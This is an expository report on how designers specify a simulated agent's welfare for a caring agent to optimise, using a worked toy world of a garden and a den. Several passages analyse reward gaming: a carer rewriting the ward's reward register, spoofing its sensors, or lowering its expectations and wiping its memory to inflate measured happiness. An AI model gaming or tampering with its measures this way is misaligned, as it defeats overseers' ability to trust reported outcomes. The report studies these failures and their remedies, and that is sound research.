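# How to Specify Another Agent's Welfare in a Simulated World

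## The design problem and a small example world

Researchers in reinforcement learning and artificial life build simulated worlds, which are computer programs in which software agents move about, use up resources and affect one another. Some of these researchers want one agent to look after another, for instance by handing over food it could have eaten or by holding a door open. To train an agent to do this, a designer has to give it a goal that the program can compute. The designer therefore has to choose something in the simulation, usually a number, to represent the other agent's welfare, or how well it is doing.

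In this report, the carer is the agent that does the caring, and the ward is the agent whose welfare counts. The welfare measure, or proxy, is the quantity that stands for the ward's welfare. Papers use different names for the two agents. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) studies a "possessor" that has food and a "partner" that cannot reach any. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) has an "altruistic agent" that learns to widen the choices of a "leader". The main candidates for the measure are the ward's reward signal (the number it learns to accumulate), internal variables such as its energy, the choices it makes, its survival, and the range of states it can reach. All of these are fairly easy to measure in a small simulation, but it is much harder to say which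 of them, if any, amounts to the ward doing well.

The measure also has to affect what the carer does, and a designer can arrange this in more than one way. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) contrasts adding a term for the ward's welfare to the score that the carer maximises with coupling the two agents. In the coupled case, the ward's distress raises the carer's own distress, and the carer relieves both while looking after itself. Sanyal also points out that "helping" can be easy to produce in a simulation. An agent may help because its reward function already contains the other agent's welfare, or because its available actions favour helping. This is not a problem for a designer who only wants the behaviour, but it means that a carer's helpfulness is evidence of what the designer specified, and not much evidence of anything like sympathy.

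### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, without being told which actions are right. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the standard account. At each time step the world is in some state. In the simplest models, the state is a complete description of the world, including where the agents are, how much energy each has, and whether a door is open. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance. The agent then receives a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible.

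Many tasks run in episodes, in which the world starts afresh, runs until it reaches a terminal state or a fixed step limit, and then resets. Yoshida and Man's simplest world resets when either agent has spent ten steps in a row at low energy. Such a rule can create an unintended incentive. If a carer earns reward at every step and the ward's death ends the episode, the carer has a reason to keep the ward alive that has nothing to do with the welfare measure. Sanyal lets the carer's episode continue after the ward dies to remove this incentive.

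Rewards that come later usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that takes 15 steps to reach is worth 0.86 now, and one that takes 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 it attends only to the immediate reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at any given step, which makes 0.99 a natural choice for an agent that expects to last about a hundred steps. When the designer knows the length of the episode in advance, γ can be 1, and the return is a plain total.

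When the world has two agents, each has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what both of them do. Theorists call this a Markov game. The two rewards need to be kept separate. The designer writes the carer's reward to produce caring behaviour, whereas the ward's reward is part of how the ward works and is one of the candidates for the welfare measure. Murphy draws an agent that computes its reward internally, by comparing its situation with its goal, and also describes the formal convention in which the environment sends the reward. Either way, a running program stores the reward as a number in a memory location, the reward register, and a carer with enough access could write to it.

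### Two reasons for the exercise

One reason to study caring agents is that the ward stands in for human beings. Franzmeyer and colleagues have personal assistants, warehouse robots, autonomous vehicles and recommender systems in mind. People struggle to state their goals in full, they argue, and those goals may be ambiguous or contradict one another, so that hand-written rewards for helpful behaviour "can easily be misstated". A simulation gives the researcher an advantage here that nobody has with people. The leader in their experiments is a program whose reward the experimenters know. They can train the carer on a substitute measure, keep the leader's reward out of its training, and then use that reward to score how much the carer helped. (The scoring treats the ward's reward as its welfare, which is one of the things in question.)

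The other reason is that the ward might have interests of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, the most common view among philosophers is invariabilism, which holds that a single account of well-being applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including non-human animals and perhaps AI systems. Whether any program is such an individual is disputed, and nobody needs to think that an agent with one energy variable qualifies. Sanyal explicitly declines to claim that even more elaborate agents are conscious or have moral status. This reason matters most to designers who expect to build richer agents and want the specification ready before they do.

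A measure that serves one purpose may fail the other. If the ward is a stand-in for people, the measure needs a counterpart in people, who have no reward register that a robot could read. Errors then cause harm later, when the trained carer looks after a real person. If the ward has interests of its own, the measure only has to fit the ward, but errors cause harm immediately. A carer that learns by trial and error may starve the ward in several thousand episodes before it learns to bring food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes variabilists, some of whom think that humans and non-humans need different accounts of well-being. If they are right, a designer could describe the ward's welfare perfectly and still learn little about the people it represents.

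### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers use "welfare", or "well-being", to mean what is good for someone in itself, apart from anything it leads to. A meal is good for a hungry animal because of its effects, and the philosophical question is which of those effects are good for the animal in themselves. Philosophers usually group the answers into three kinds.

Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist will look in the simulation for whatever plays the role of pleasure and pain. The most obvious candidate is the reward signal. Another is the distance of the ward's energy from its proper level, which somewhat resembles discomfort.

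Desire theories hold that welfare consists in the fulfilment of one's desires, and a desire theorist will treat the ward's choices as evidence of what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that economists adopted this approach because pleasure and pain are inside people's heads and hard to measure, whereas choices could reveal preferences. That reason does not apply in a simulation, where the designer can read the ward's internal numbers as easily as its movements. Desire theories also lend some support to measuring the ward's options, because a carer that does not know what the ward wants can still keep many goals within the ward's reach.

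Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. For a very simple ward, the list may include little more than survival, health and freedom to act, and a designer can write a measure for each.

The accounts of welfare don't correspond exactly to the measures. A reward signal is used for training, and calling it pleasure is a further claim about the ward. A desire theorist could equally interpret it as representing what the ward wants. Some philosophers defend hybrid accounts, in which an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. For a simulated ward, that would mean counting an open door as a benefit only if the ward is inclined to go through it. Adding up a measure over time also involves an assumption about whether timing matters. Philosophers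 disagree about whether a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same total that gets worse. A plain sum scores the two equally, while a discounted sum scores the declining life higher.

### Gaming and misdescription

Gaming means raising the measure without making the ward better off. Its most direct form is tampering, in which the carer alters whatever produces the measure, such as a sensor or the reward register. Misdescription is a gap between the measure and the ward's welfare that exists before anyone optimises the measure.

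A designer can test for misdescription without a carer, by letting the ward act alone and checking whether the measure is higher when the ward is better off. Franzmeyer and colleagues made a similar check when they mapped their estimates of choice for a leader alone on a grid and found the lowest values in a dead end, as one would hope. Gaming appears only once something is trying to raise the measure. The two faults also need different remedies. Locking the register that holds the score stops the carer from writing to it, but doesn't fix a measure that omits half of what matters. A fuller description of welfare gives no protection if the carer can write the final number itself. In practice the faults often occur together, because an optimiser will sacrifice whatever the measure omits if that raises the score. An omission that does the ward little harm in ordinary running may do it great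 harm once a carer has learned to exploit it.

### The garden and the den

The following invented world is small enough to work through by hand. Its food comes from Yoshida and Man's set-up, and its door comes from a scenario by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which the leader can reach an apple only if the altruistic agent stands on a switch.

There are two rooms, a den and a garden, with a door between them that only the carer can work. The world runs for 10 steps. The ward starts in the den with energy 5, which is also its set point, the value at which its energy is supposed to stay. It loses 1 unit of energy a step and dies when its energy reaches 0. Its reward register records 1 for each step in the garden and 0 for each step in the den. Whenever the door is open, the ward goes straight to the garden and earns the garden's reward from the first step. The carer commits itself at the start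 to one of four plans:

- HELP: the door is open, and the carer brings a meal worth 2 units of energy every second step.
- CONFINE: the door is shut, and the carer brings a meal worth 1 unit every step.
- REWRITE: the door is shut, there are no meals, and the carer sets the ward's reward register to write 10 a step.
- LEAVE ALONE: the door is open, and there are no meals.

The energy column of the table below shows the sum of the squared differences between the ward's energy and 5, measured at the end of each step through the tenth step or the step in which the ward dies. Under HELP, the energy alternates between falling to 4 and returning to 5 with a meal (4 − 1 + 2). It is 1 unit short at five of the ten readings, so the sum is 5 × 1² = 5. Under CONFINE, each meal replaces the energy lost in that step, so the sum is 0. Under REWRITE and LEAVE ALONE, the energy runs 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and the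 ward dies at the end of step 5, so the sum is 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55.

Under HELP, the ward gets ten steps in the garden at 1 each, for a total of 10. Under CONFINE, it gets ten steps in the den at 0 each, for a total of 0. Under REWRITE, it gets five steps at 10 each, for a total of 50. Under LEAVE ALONE, it gets five steps in the garden at 1 each, for a total of 5. "Rooms reachable" is the number of rooms the ward can be in while it is alive.

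| Plan | Ward's total reward | Summed squared deviation of energy (lower is better) | Steps lived | Rooms reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| CONFINE | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| REWRITE | 50 | 55 | 5 | 1 |
| LEAVE ALONE | 5 | 55 | 5 | 2 |

The ward's choices have no column, because behind a shut door it has no choice to make.

A carer that maximises the ward's total reward will pick REWRITE by a wide margin, and one that minimises the deviation of energy will pick CONFINE. HELP and CONFINE tie on steps lived, although the ward spends those steps in the garden under HELP and in a locked den under CONFINE. LEAVE ALONE scores the same as HELP on rooms reachable, even though it lets the ward starve. The designer's settings also matter within a single column. The totals in the table use γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, HELP's return drops from 10 to about 6.5 and LEAVE ALONE's from 5 to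 about 4.1, so half a lifetime in the garden scores nearly two-thirds as much as a whole one. With γ = 0, the two plans tie at 1.

REWRITE is a case of tampering, because the register is a fair record of time in the garden unless the carer writes to it. LEAVE ALONE is a pure case of misdescription. The carer only leaves the door open, and a starving ward still gets the maximum score on the count of rooms. CONFINE lies between them. The carer falsifies nothing, and the ward's energy really is at its set point throughout, but the energy measure leaves out the garden. A carer that cares only about energy will therefore shut the door to gain the last 5 points.

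The example limits the carer to four plans and rules out mixtures so that the conflicts between measures stay visible. If mixtures were allowed, the carer could open the door and also provide a meal worth 1 every step. This would score 10, 0, 10 and 2, which equals or beats HELP in every column. If the carer also rewrote the register, the total reward would be 100 whether the door was open or shut, so a carer that maximised reward would no longer have any reason to open it.

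HELP is the best of the four plans for the ward, but this is a judgement that no calculation in the example establishes. HELP ties for first on survival and rooms, and comes second on reward and energy. It does at least as well as LEAVE ALONE on all four measures. For every other pair of plans, each plan does better than the other on at least one measure, so somebody has to decide which measure to trust.

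The judgement rests on three beliefs about the ward: that starving is bad for it, that the garden is worth something to it (it does go there whenever it can), and that the 10s in the register are worth nothing. A critic could dispute any of them, but the third is the one with a philosophical literature. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person whatever experiences she found most valuable, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that none of it was real. He thought that plugging in would be a mistake, and many philosophers have taken this as a refutation of hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it methodologically unsound to dismiss hedonism after a quick run through the thought experiment. A hedonist who believed that the number in the register was the ward's pleasure would compare five steps at 10 with ten steps at 1 and favour REWRITE. Anyone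 who replies that the register is only a register is making a claim about what kind of thing the ward is, and the rules of the example do not settle that.

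## Pointing to the other agent's reward signal

The simplest way to make a carer look after a ward is to give it the ward's reward, by copying the number in the ward's reward register into the carer's at each step. A carer with needs of its own can instead receive its own reward + w × the ward's reward, where w is a weight. Either version takes a line of code and needs no theory of what is good for the ward. The ward's own training pushes it to raise the number, so both agents work toward the same thing. In the garden example, a carer that could not tamper with the register would pick HELP, which gives the ward the most reward.

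That is the right answer, but the carer reaches it partly by luck. A reward signal works if the ward's better actions score higher than its worse ones, and many different signals do this equally well but can give very different totals for the same life.

### No zero and no unit

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by a positive number c and then adds a constant d. A total reward of G over T steps becomes cG + dT. If T is fixed, dT is the same for every plan, so the plans keep their ranking. Daswani and Leike (2015) note in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the agent can detect no essential difference between the original and rescaled problems, although its total reward may have changed enormously.

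In the garden, T depends on the carer, who decides whether the ward eats. The constant therefore adds 10d under the two plans where the ward lives ten steps, and 5d under the others, where it lives five.

| Plan | Reward as designed | 2 subtracted from each reward | 2 subtracted, dead steps counted | 9 added to each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 10 | −10 | −10 | 100 |
| CONFINE | 0 | −20 | −20 | 90 |
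| REWRITE | 50 | 40 | 30 | 95 |
| LEAVE ALONE | 5 | −5 | −15 | 50 |

With 2 subtracted from the reward for each step, HELP scores −10 and LEAVE ALONE −5, so a carer that cannot write to the register will let the ward starve. The ranking flips at a subtraction of 1, where both plans total 0. The ward's behaviour does not reveal the change. It still heads for the garden, because it earns −1 a step there and −2 in the den, and it cannot feed itself, so its choices do not affect how long it lives. Adding 9 instead makes each step of life worth so much that HELP beats even REWRITE. CONFINE then scores almost as well as HELP, because a step in the den is worth nearly as much as a step in the garden.

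*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the same reversal for an idealised agent that knows its environment exactly. In that formalism, death has an implicit reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome for the agent. If they run from −1 to 0, death is the best outcome, and the agent will take a fatal action if one is available. A carer that receives the ward's rewards will value the ward's death in the same way. Designers often use negative rewards, such as a small penalty per step to make an agent finish sooner.

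One remedy is to give death an explicit reward. In the garden, the designer could let a dead ward keep collecting rewards until step 10, at 0 a step before the subtraction and −2 a step after it. The subtraction then lowers every plan's total by 20, so HELP again beats LEAVE ALONE by the original 5. But the designer now has to decide what death is worth. At 0, a step spent dead equals a step spent in the den, so the carer would be indifferent between locking the ward up for ten steps and killing it at once. The designer can't tell from the ward's reward signal whether that is right.

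The missing unit matters when the carer has something to divide. Suppose two wards run identical programs, except that a step in the garden gives one a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 100. They learn and behave alike, but a carer that maximises the sum of their rewards and has food for only one will feed the ward with the larger rewards. The effect of the weight w also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the ward's rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying w by 100, so a scale chosen for numerical convenience can make a selfish carer selfless.

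An obvious fix is to rescale each ward's welfare so that its worst possible state is −1 and its best is 1, but some wards may be capable of more welfare than others, and rescaling would hide that difference. Fischer and Sebo (2023) raise this objection in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, where they consider the same model for comparing people, animals and possible AI systems. In their example, an elephant's welfare runs from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be, at −0.09, is then worse off than an ant at 50%, at −0.0045. Rescaling both animals' welfare to run from −1 to 1 would reverse this ranking.

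Setting the ranges requires an observable proxy for how intense a subject's experiences can be, and Fischer and Sebo warn that a proxy that works across animal species may not work for silicon-based systems. Two copies of one program are easier to compare because they share a design, and their designer can at least require the same units for both. Fischer and Sebo also argue that some decisions don't require comparing intensities. A carer can prefer any plan that makes one ward better off and none worse off, as long as it knows the direction in which each ward's welfare changes. This rule doesn't help the carer choose which of two hungry wards should get the only meal.

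### Rewards as teaching aids

Designers also alter rewards on purpose, to speed up learning. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task teaches an agent very little about the steps on the way, so designers add hints, a practice known as shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the designer adds to the reward, in the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*,

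F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F does not change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: apart from positive rescaling, any other change may leave the agent with a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

This is safe because the potentials cancel. Over an episode, each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. If the terminal state has potential 0, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no plan can change that value.

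Suppose the den has potential 0 and the garden 3, with γ = 1. Under HELP, the ward's register now shows 4 on the first step, 1 on each of the next eight, and −2 on the last, when the ward leaves the garden for the terminal state. The total is still 10. LEAVE ALONE gives 4, 1, 1, 1 and −2, which is still 5. A carer that maximises the undiscounted total will choose as it did before, but the reading at any one moment no longer tracks how the ward is doing. It falls to −2 while the ward is well fed and in the garden. A carer that discounts more steeply than the designer assumed will overrate getting the ward into the garden. With a discount factor of 0.9, it counts the initial bonus of 3 in full and the final penalty of 3 as about 1.2. If the designer forgets the penalty for leaving, a ward that steps in and out earns 4 every two steps, against 2 for staying inside, and a carer rewarded by the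 same signal has a reason to keep it moving.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimates of its actions' worth are higher by exactly the potential. The paper proves that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable. Yet their reward registers hold different numbers. If reward were welfare, one learner would be better off than the other at moments when both learn and do the same things.

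The twins are one example of a more general ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit an agent's behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. It also extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies. So even a designer who reads the register perfectly finds only one member of a large family of reward functions, and the ward would have behaved the same way with many of the others.

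Potential-based hints at least cancel out in the end. Other teaching rewards do not. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, separate an objective reward, which describes what the designer wants done, from a subjective reward, which is what the agent receives and learns from. The designer searches for the subjective reward that leads the agent to collect the most objective reward. Theirs has three parts:

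f = w₁·Objective + w₂·Expect + w₃·Compare

Objective is the task reward r. Expect is r minus the agent's current estimate of the action's value, so a success the agent already expects counts for less. Compare is r − ρ, where ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets.

Dubey and colleagues placed such agents on a seven-by-seven grid with food in one square. Over 2,500 steps, the best agent with only the Compare term collected an average objective reward of 2,097, compared with 1,322 for the best agent with the plain task reward. A smaller world of four squares shows why. An agent with an aspiration level ρ of 0.95 receives −0.95 in every empty square and 0.05 at the food, so it keeps leaving empty squares for ones it hasn't tried. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 receives 0.1 for standing in an empty square and will most likely never find the food.

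Put two such wards in front of a carer that reads their subjective rewards. The one in the empty square gets 0.1 a step and the one at the food gets 0.05, so the carer will conclude that the hungry ward is doing better. Dubey and colleagues explore what follows if subjective reward is a rough model of momentary happiness. On that reading, agents with low expectations were very happy and performed badly, while the best performers went through a moderate amount of unhappiness. In a different task, with ten nearly equal options, comparison brought no gain in performance and only lowered the subjective reward. (They admit that the definition of happiness is very simple, and that it blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it.)

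Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, add a fourth term, a penalty for pain. They use the same search over reward functions, which they credit to a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto on where rewards come from. "Pain", which has a normal and a chronic version, is the probability the agent assigns to being in a hidden state of that name, given whether its recent happiness was negative. In a grid where the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step life, the best chronic-pain agent with the Objective and Expect terms collected an average of 4,215, against 3,814 for the best normal-pain agent and 2,371 for the best agent without pain. The chronic-pain agent's cumulative "well-being", meaning its subjective reward, was negative throughout its life. Its momentary well-being rose to about zero only when it was at the food.

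The parameters explain much of this. In the chronic model, a noxious signal has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in the pain state. The signals therefore carry no information about that state, and the probability of pain always stays near 0.78. With the weight of 0.5 that the search selected, the pain term in effect subtracts about 0.39 from every reward, which is the constant d again. Since the agent's life has a fixed length, this constant doesn't change the best policy and affects only how the agent learns.

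The performance result also calls for some caution. Petrowski and Gašić selected the best performers from 312,130 reward functions in each environment, the chronic model also produced the worst performers in the same category, and the two kinds of pain performed equally well where the food did not move. But the problem for a carer remains even if the result is not robust. If that sum is the ward's welfare, the ward leads a wretched life, and a carer able to end it early would do so. If the constant is only a device that makes the agent explore, there may be nothing wrong with the ward. The designer could instead give the carer the objective reward, which leaves the constant out. But that reward measures what the designer wants from the ward, and it could be high for a ward whose job is bad for it.

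### Writing to the register

In all these cases the register accurately records the rewards the designer chose, but in REWRITE the carer changes the record. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process, meaning that tampering helps it get something else. The paper distinguishes reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the rule that turns situations into rewards, from RF-input tampering, in which the agent leaves the rule alone but corrupts the information the rule uses.

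REWRITE changes the reward rule to give 10 at every step. A carer could also corrupt the rule's input by tampering with the ward's location sensor so that it always shows the garden. The unchanged rule would then give 1 per step to a ward in a locked den. If the carer also provided CONFINE's meals, the ward's total reward would be 10, the same as under HELP, and the energy measure would also be perfect.

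Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that interferes with its own reward. A carer can do this by changing the ward's reward, so locking the carer's register doesn't help if the carer can still change the ward's. The ward misses its supper and also loses the ability to learn from its reward. Once every step gives it a reward of 10 no matter what it does, it may stop going to the garden even when somebody opens the door.

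Everitt and colleagues describe design principles against each kind of tampering and conclude that together the principles can prevent both kinds from being instrumental goals. A designer could apply the same thinking in the garden by having the carer score every plan with the reward rule as it stood at the start. REWRITE's five steps in the den would then be worth 0 each, however large the numbers that later appear in the register. The carer would also score plans by its own best estimate of where the ward will be, so doctoring a sensor would gain it nothing. REWRITE would then total 0, and HELP would score highest with 10.

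This repair requires the carer to have an accurate picture of the ward's situation, and a designer who can supply one has less need of the register. Even an incorruptible carer still follows a bad rule, so if the rule subtracts 2 from every reward, the carer will let the ward starve.

### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike identify reward with pleasure and deny that either is happiness. They look for a better number among the things a learning agent already computes, and they set aside the question of whether the agent is conscious of any of it. They want a definition to meet four conditions:

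- Scaling: multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant should make no difference to happiness.
- Subjectivity: happiness should depend only on information that the agent has.
- Commensurability: it should be possible to compare the happiness of different agents.
- Agreement: the definition should match experimental data on human happiness.

Their proposal uses the agent's value estimate V, which is the return the agent expects from its present position onwards. Happiness at a given step is

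happiness = r + γV(after) − V(before)

This is the temporal-difference error, which many learning algorithms use to correct V. The agent is happy when the error is positive and unhappy when it is negative. V is the agent's own estimate and may be badly wrong.

Daswani and Leike split the formula into two parts. The payout is the reward minus the reward the agent expected. The good news is how much better the agent's future now looks than the agent expected it to look, discounted by γ. In their example, a flight attendant gives Mary a free drink on a budget flight. As she starts to drink it, she hears over the intercom that the engines have failed. The payout is positive but the news is terrible, so on balance she is unhappy. Each part can come from luck or from pessimism. If Mary had already been sure that the plane would crash, the announcement would hardly change her outlook, and she would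 be pleased about the drink.

An agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. If V is correct, V(before) is by definition the average of r + γV(after), so subtracting V(before) from that average gives zero. Individual steps can still go better or worse than expected, but these differences cancel out on average. Daswani and Leike connect this to the hedonic treadmill, the observation that people tend to return to a baseline level of happiness after events such as winning a lottery or becoming paralysed.

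An agent's expected happiness can also be negative. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the value of the best policy while the agent follows another, for instance one that makes random moves to explore. Once such an agent has learned the best policy's value, its expected happiness is never positive, because it compares what it actually does with the best it could do. Suppose a ward with γ = 0.9 lives forever and can receive 1 per step by staying in the garden. The best policy is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the ward wanders into the den for one step, it receives 0 and faces a future still worth 10, or 9 after discounting, so its happiness is 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. A ward that strays one step in ten averages −0.1. Daswani and Leike infer that SARSA, which evaluates the policy the agent is actually following, makes for a happier agent than Q-learning.

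The definition meets the four conditions only in part. Subjectivity holds. On scaling, after the agent has adjusted to the new rewards, V becomes cV + d/(1 − γ). The constant d cancels and happiness is c times what it was, so only its sign survives. That also limits comparison between agents, since the sign can show whether an agent is happy but the size cannot show which of two agents is happier. (The definition does treat Wiewiora's twins alike. They make the same updates, and the updates come from the prediction errors.)

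To check agreement with human data, Daswani and Leike used a smartphone experiment that Rutledge and colleagues had run with 18,420 people. Each participant made 30 choices between a sure number of points and a gamble, and rated their happiness every two or three trials. Daswani and Leike dropped 762 people whose ratings never varied, then calculated the correlation between predicted happiness and each remaining person's ratings, which averaged 0.56. A model in which happiness is accumulated reward did slightly better, at 0.59, and Rutledge and colleagues' own model reached 0.60. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so a reward and a surprise were nearly the same thing, which made the theories hard to distinguish with these data.

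As a measure for a carer to raise, the definition is flawed even if nobody games it. A ward that has learned exactly what HELP brings has an expected happiness of zero, and so does a ward that has learned exactly what CONFINE brings. The definition measures changes in fortune rather than its level, so it cannot distinguish a good life from a bad one once the ward is used to it. A hedonist could also object that if pleasure is the reward, as Daswani and Leike hold, then hedonism about welfare points back to the reward.

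The definition still depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward when the carer controls the ward's lifespan. If V is held fixed and set to 0 at death, the ward's discounted happiness over an episode sums to its return minus V at the start, because the intermediate values cancel just as the potentials did in shaping. The starting value is the same for every plan, so the carer ranks the plans exactly as it would by reward. With 2 subtracted from every reward, a ward that expects ten steps in the garden at −1 each starts with a value of −10. HELP gives it what it expected, for a total happiness of 0. LEAVE ALONE gives −5 − (−10) = 5, because the ward dies early and receives less negative reward than it expected. In the scaling argument, d cancels only if the ward's life never ends.

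In practice V changes as the ward learns, and the carer can exploit this. Daswani and Leike observe that an agent whose estimates stayed below the worst possible return would be happy at every step. They do not think this is a good way to live, since such an agent would take no sensible actions. In one of their examples, a pessimistic agent never leaves its starting state and gets no reward, while an optimistic one accepts a single bad step and then finds a state that gives a reward of 2 every time. Their advice is to leave the learning algorithm alone and "ask for the environment that would make this algorithm happy". But a carer is part of the ward's environment and can act sensibly on the ward's behalf, for example by bringing a pessimistic ward to the high-reward state. This removes the main drawback of low expectations, and the carer gets credit for the ward's pleasant surprises.

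A simple ward that looks only one step ahead (γ = 0) and holds a single expectation V shows how much a carer can gain by lowering expectations. The ward's happiness at each step is r − V, and V then moves towards the reward r by a fraction α of that error. Since every change in V is α times the happiness of that step, total happiness is (final V − starting V)/α. With α = 0.5, a ward that starts with V at 0 and spends ten steps in the garden has a total happiness of just under 2. A ward already used to the garden starts with V at 1 and gets 0. The carer can raise the second ward's total to almost 2 by shutting it in the den for ten steps before scoring begins, which brings V down to nearly 0, and then letting it into the garden.

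If the designer also scores the ten steps in the den, those steps subtract almost 2 and the trick no longer raises the total. The carer can still raise the total by interfering with the ward's learning. If it lowers α to 0.1, the ten steps in the garden yield about 6.5. If it wipes the ward's memory after every step, they yield 10, because the garden is a surprise each time. If it writes −10 into V before every step, they yield 110. None of these changes leaves the ward better off than a fed ward that remembers where it is, and most leave it less able to look after itself.

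Daswani and Leike mention another calculation for comparing agents, in which one agent uses its own value function to work out another's happiness, as a person might imagine being in someone else's position. This would put two wards in the same environment on one scale. A carer that scored the ward this way would gain nothing by lowering the ward's expectations, because the formula would no longer include them. It could lower its own expectations instead, unless the designer fixed its value function in advance. But with a fixed value function, total happiness is again the ward's return minus a constant, so the carer would again be maximising the ward's reward.

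## Pointing to its homeostatic variables

A homeostatic variable is an internal quantity that an agent must keep within a range to go on functioning. Animals regulate their temperature, blood sugar and water balance in a similar way, which physiologists call homeostasis. The ward in the garden has one such variable, energy, and dies when it reaches 0. Its energy level is less arbitrary than the numbers in its reward register. A designer can add 9 to every number in the register without affecting how the ward behaves, but adding 9 to its energy would give it nine more steps to live. A carer could look after a ward by keeping its homeostatic variables near their proper levels.

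### From energy to reward

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how to turn homeostatic variables into a reward. They wanted to explain why an animal finds food or warmth rewarding, and other researchers have since used their framework to train artificial agents. It has four steps:

1. List the agent's internal variables, h₁ to h_N, such as energy, water and temperature.
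2. Give each variable a set point, h*.
3. Compute the drive, a single number that grows as the variables move away from their set points: D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m), where n and m are constants that fix the shape of the function.
4. Reward the agent for reducing the drive: r = D(before) − D(after).

For a single variable with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. The energy column in the garden scores the ward this way. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same scheme and includes the case n = m = 2, where the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance.

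The reward for a meal depends on how hungry the ward is. Suppose the carer hands over a meal worth 2 units, and ignore the energy the ward loses during the step. If the ward's energy was 2, its drive falls from 9 to 1, for a reward of 8. If its energy was 3, the reward is 4. If it was already at its set point of 5, the meal pushes it 2 units too high and the reward is −4. Keramati and Gutkin wanted these effects in a model of animals, which work harder for food when they are hungry. Squaring the distance also favours many small shortfalls over a few large ones, since two shortfalls of 1 add up to a drive of 2 and a single shortfall of 2 gives a drive of 4. A carer rewarded for reducing drive will therefore attend to the hungriest ward first and won't overfeed a ward that has had enough.

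### What the reductions add up to

The total of these rewards behaves less sensibly than each reward does alone. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D_T for the drive after the last of T steps. Without discounting, the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each intermediate drive value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. A ward that the carer starves midway and feeds at the end therefore scores the same as one that never went hungry.

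We can show this in the garden by adding a plan called FAMINE, in which the door is open and the carer brings one meal worth 5 every fifth step. FAMINE uses 10 units of food, as HELP and CONFINE do. The ward's energy repeats the cycle 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. The rewards in each cycle are −1, −3, −5, −7 and +16, which sum to 0.

| Plan | Total drive reduction, γ = 1 | Total drive reduction, γ = 0.9 | Summed drive (lower is better) |
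|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 0 | −0.34 | 5 |
| CONFINE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FAMINE | 0 | −3.75 | 60 |
| LEAVE ALONE | −25 | −18.76 | 55 |

Discounting brings the hungry steps back into the total. With a discount factor γ below 1, the sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T

The drive at each step along the way now counts against the carer, with a weight of 1 − γ and a further discount for delay. Keramati and Gutkin use this to prove that an agent which maximises discounted drive reduction also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point. They suggest this is a reason for animals to discount the future, since an animal that didn't could put off correcting a dangerous deficit indefinitely. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) derives the same relation for an agent that acts continuously. The weight there is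 the logarithm of γ, which for γ = 0.99 is about −0.01, close in size to 1 − γ.

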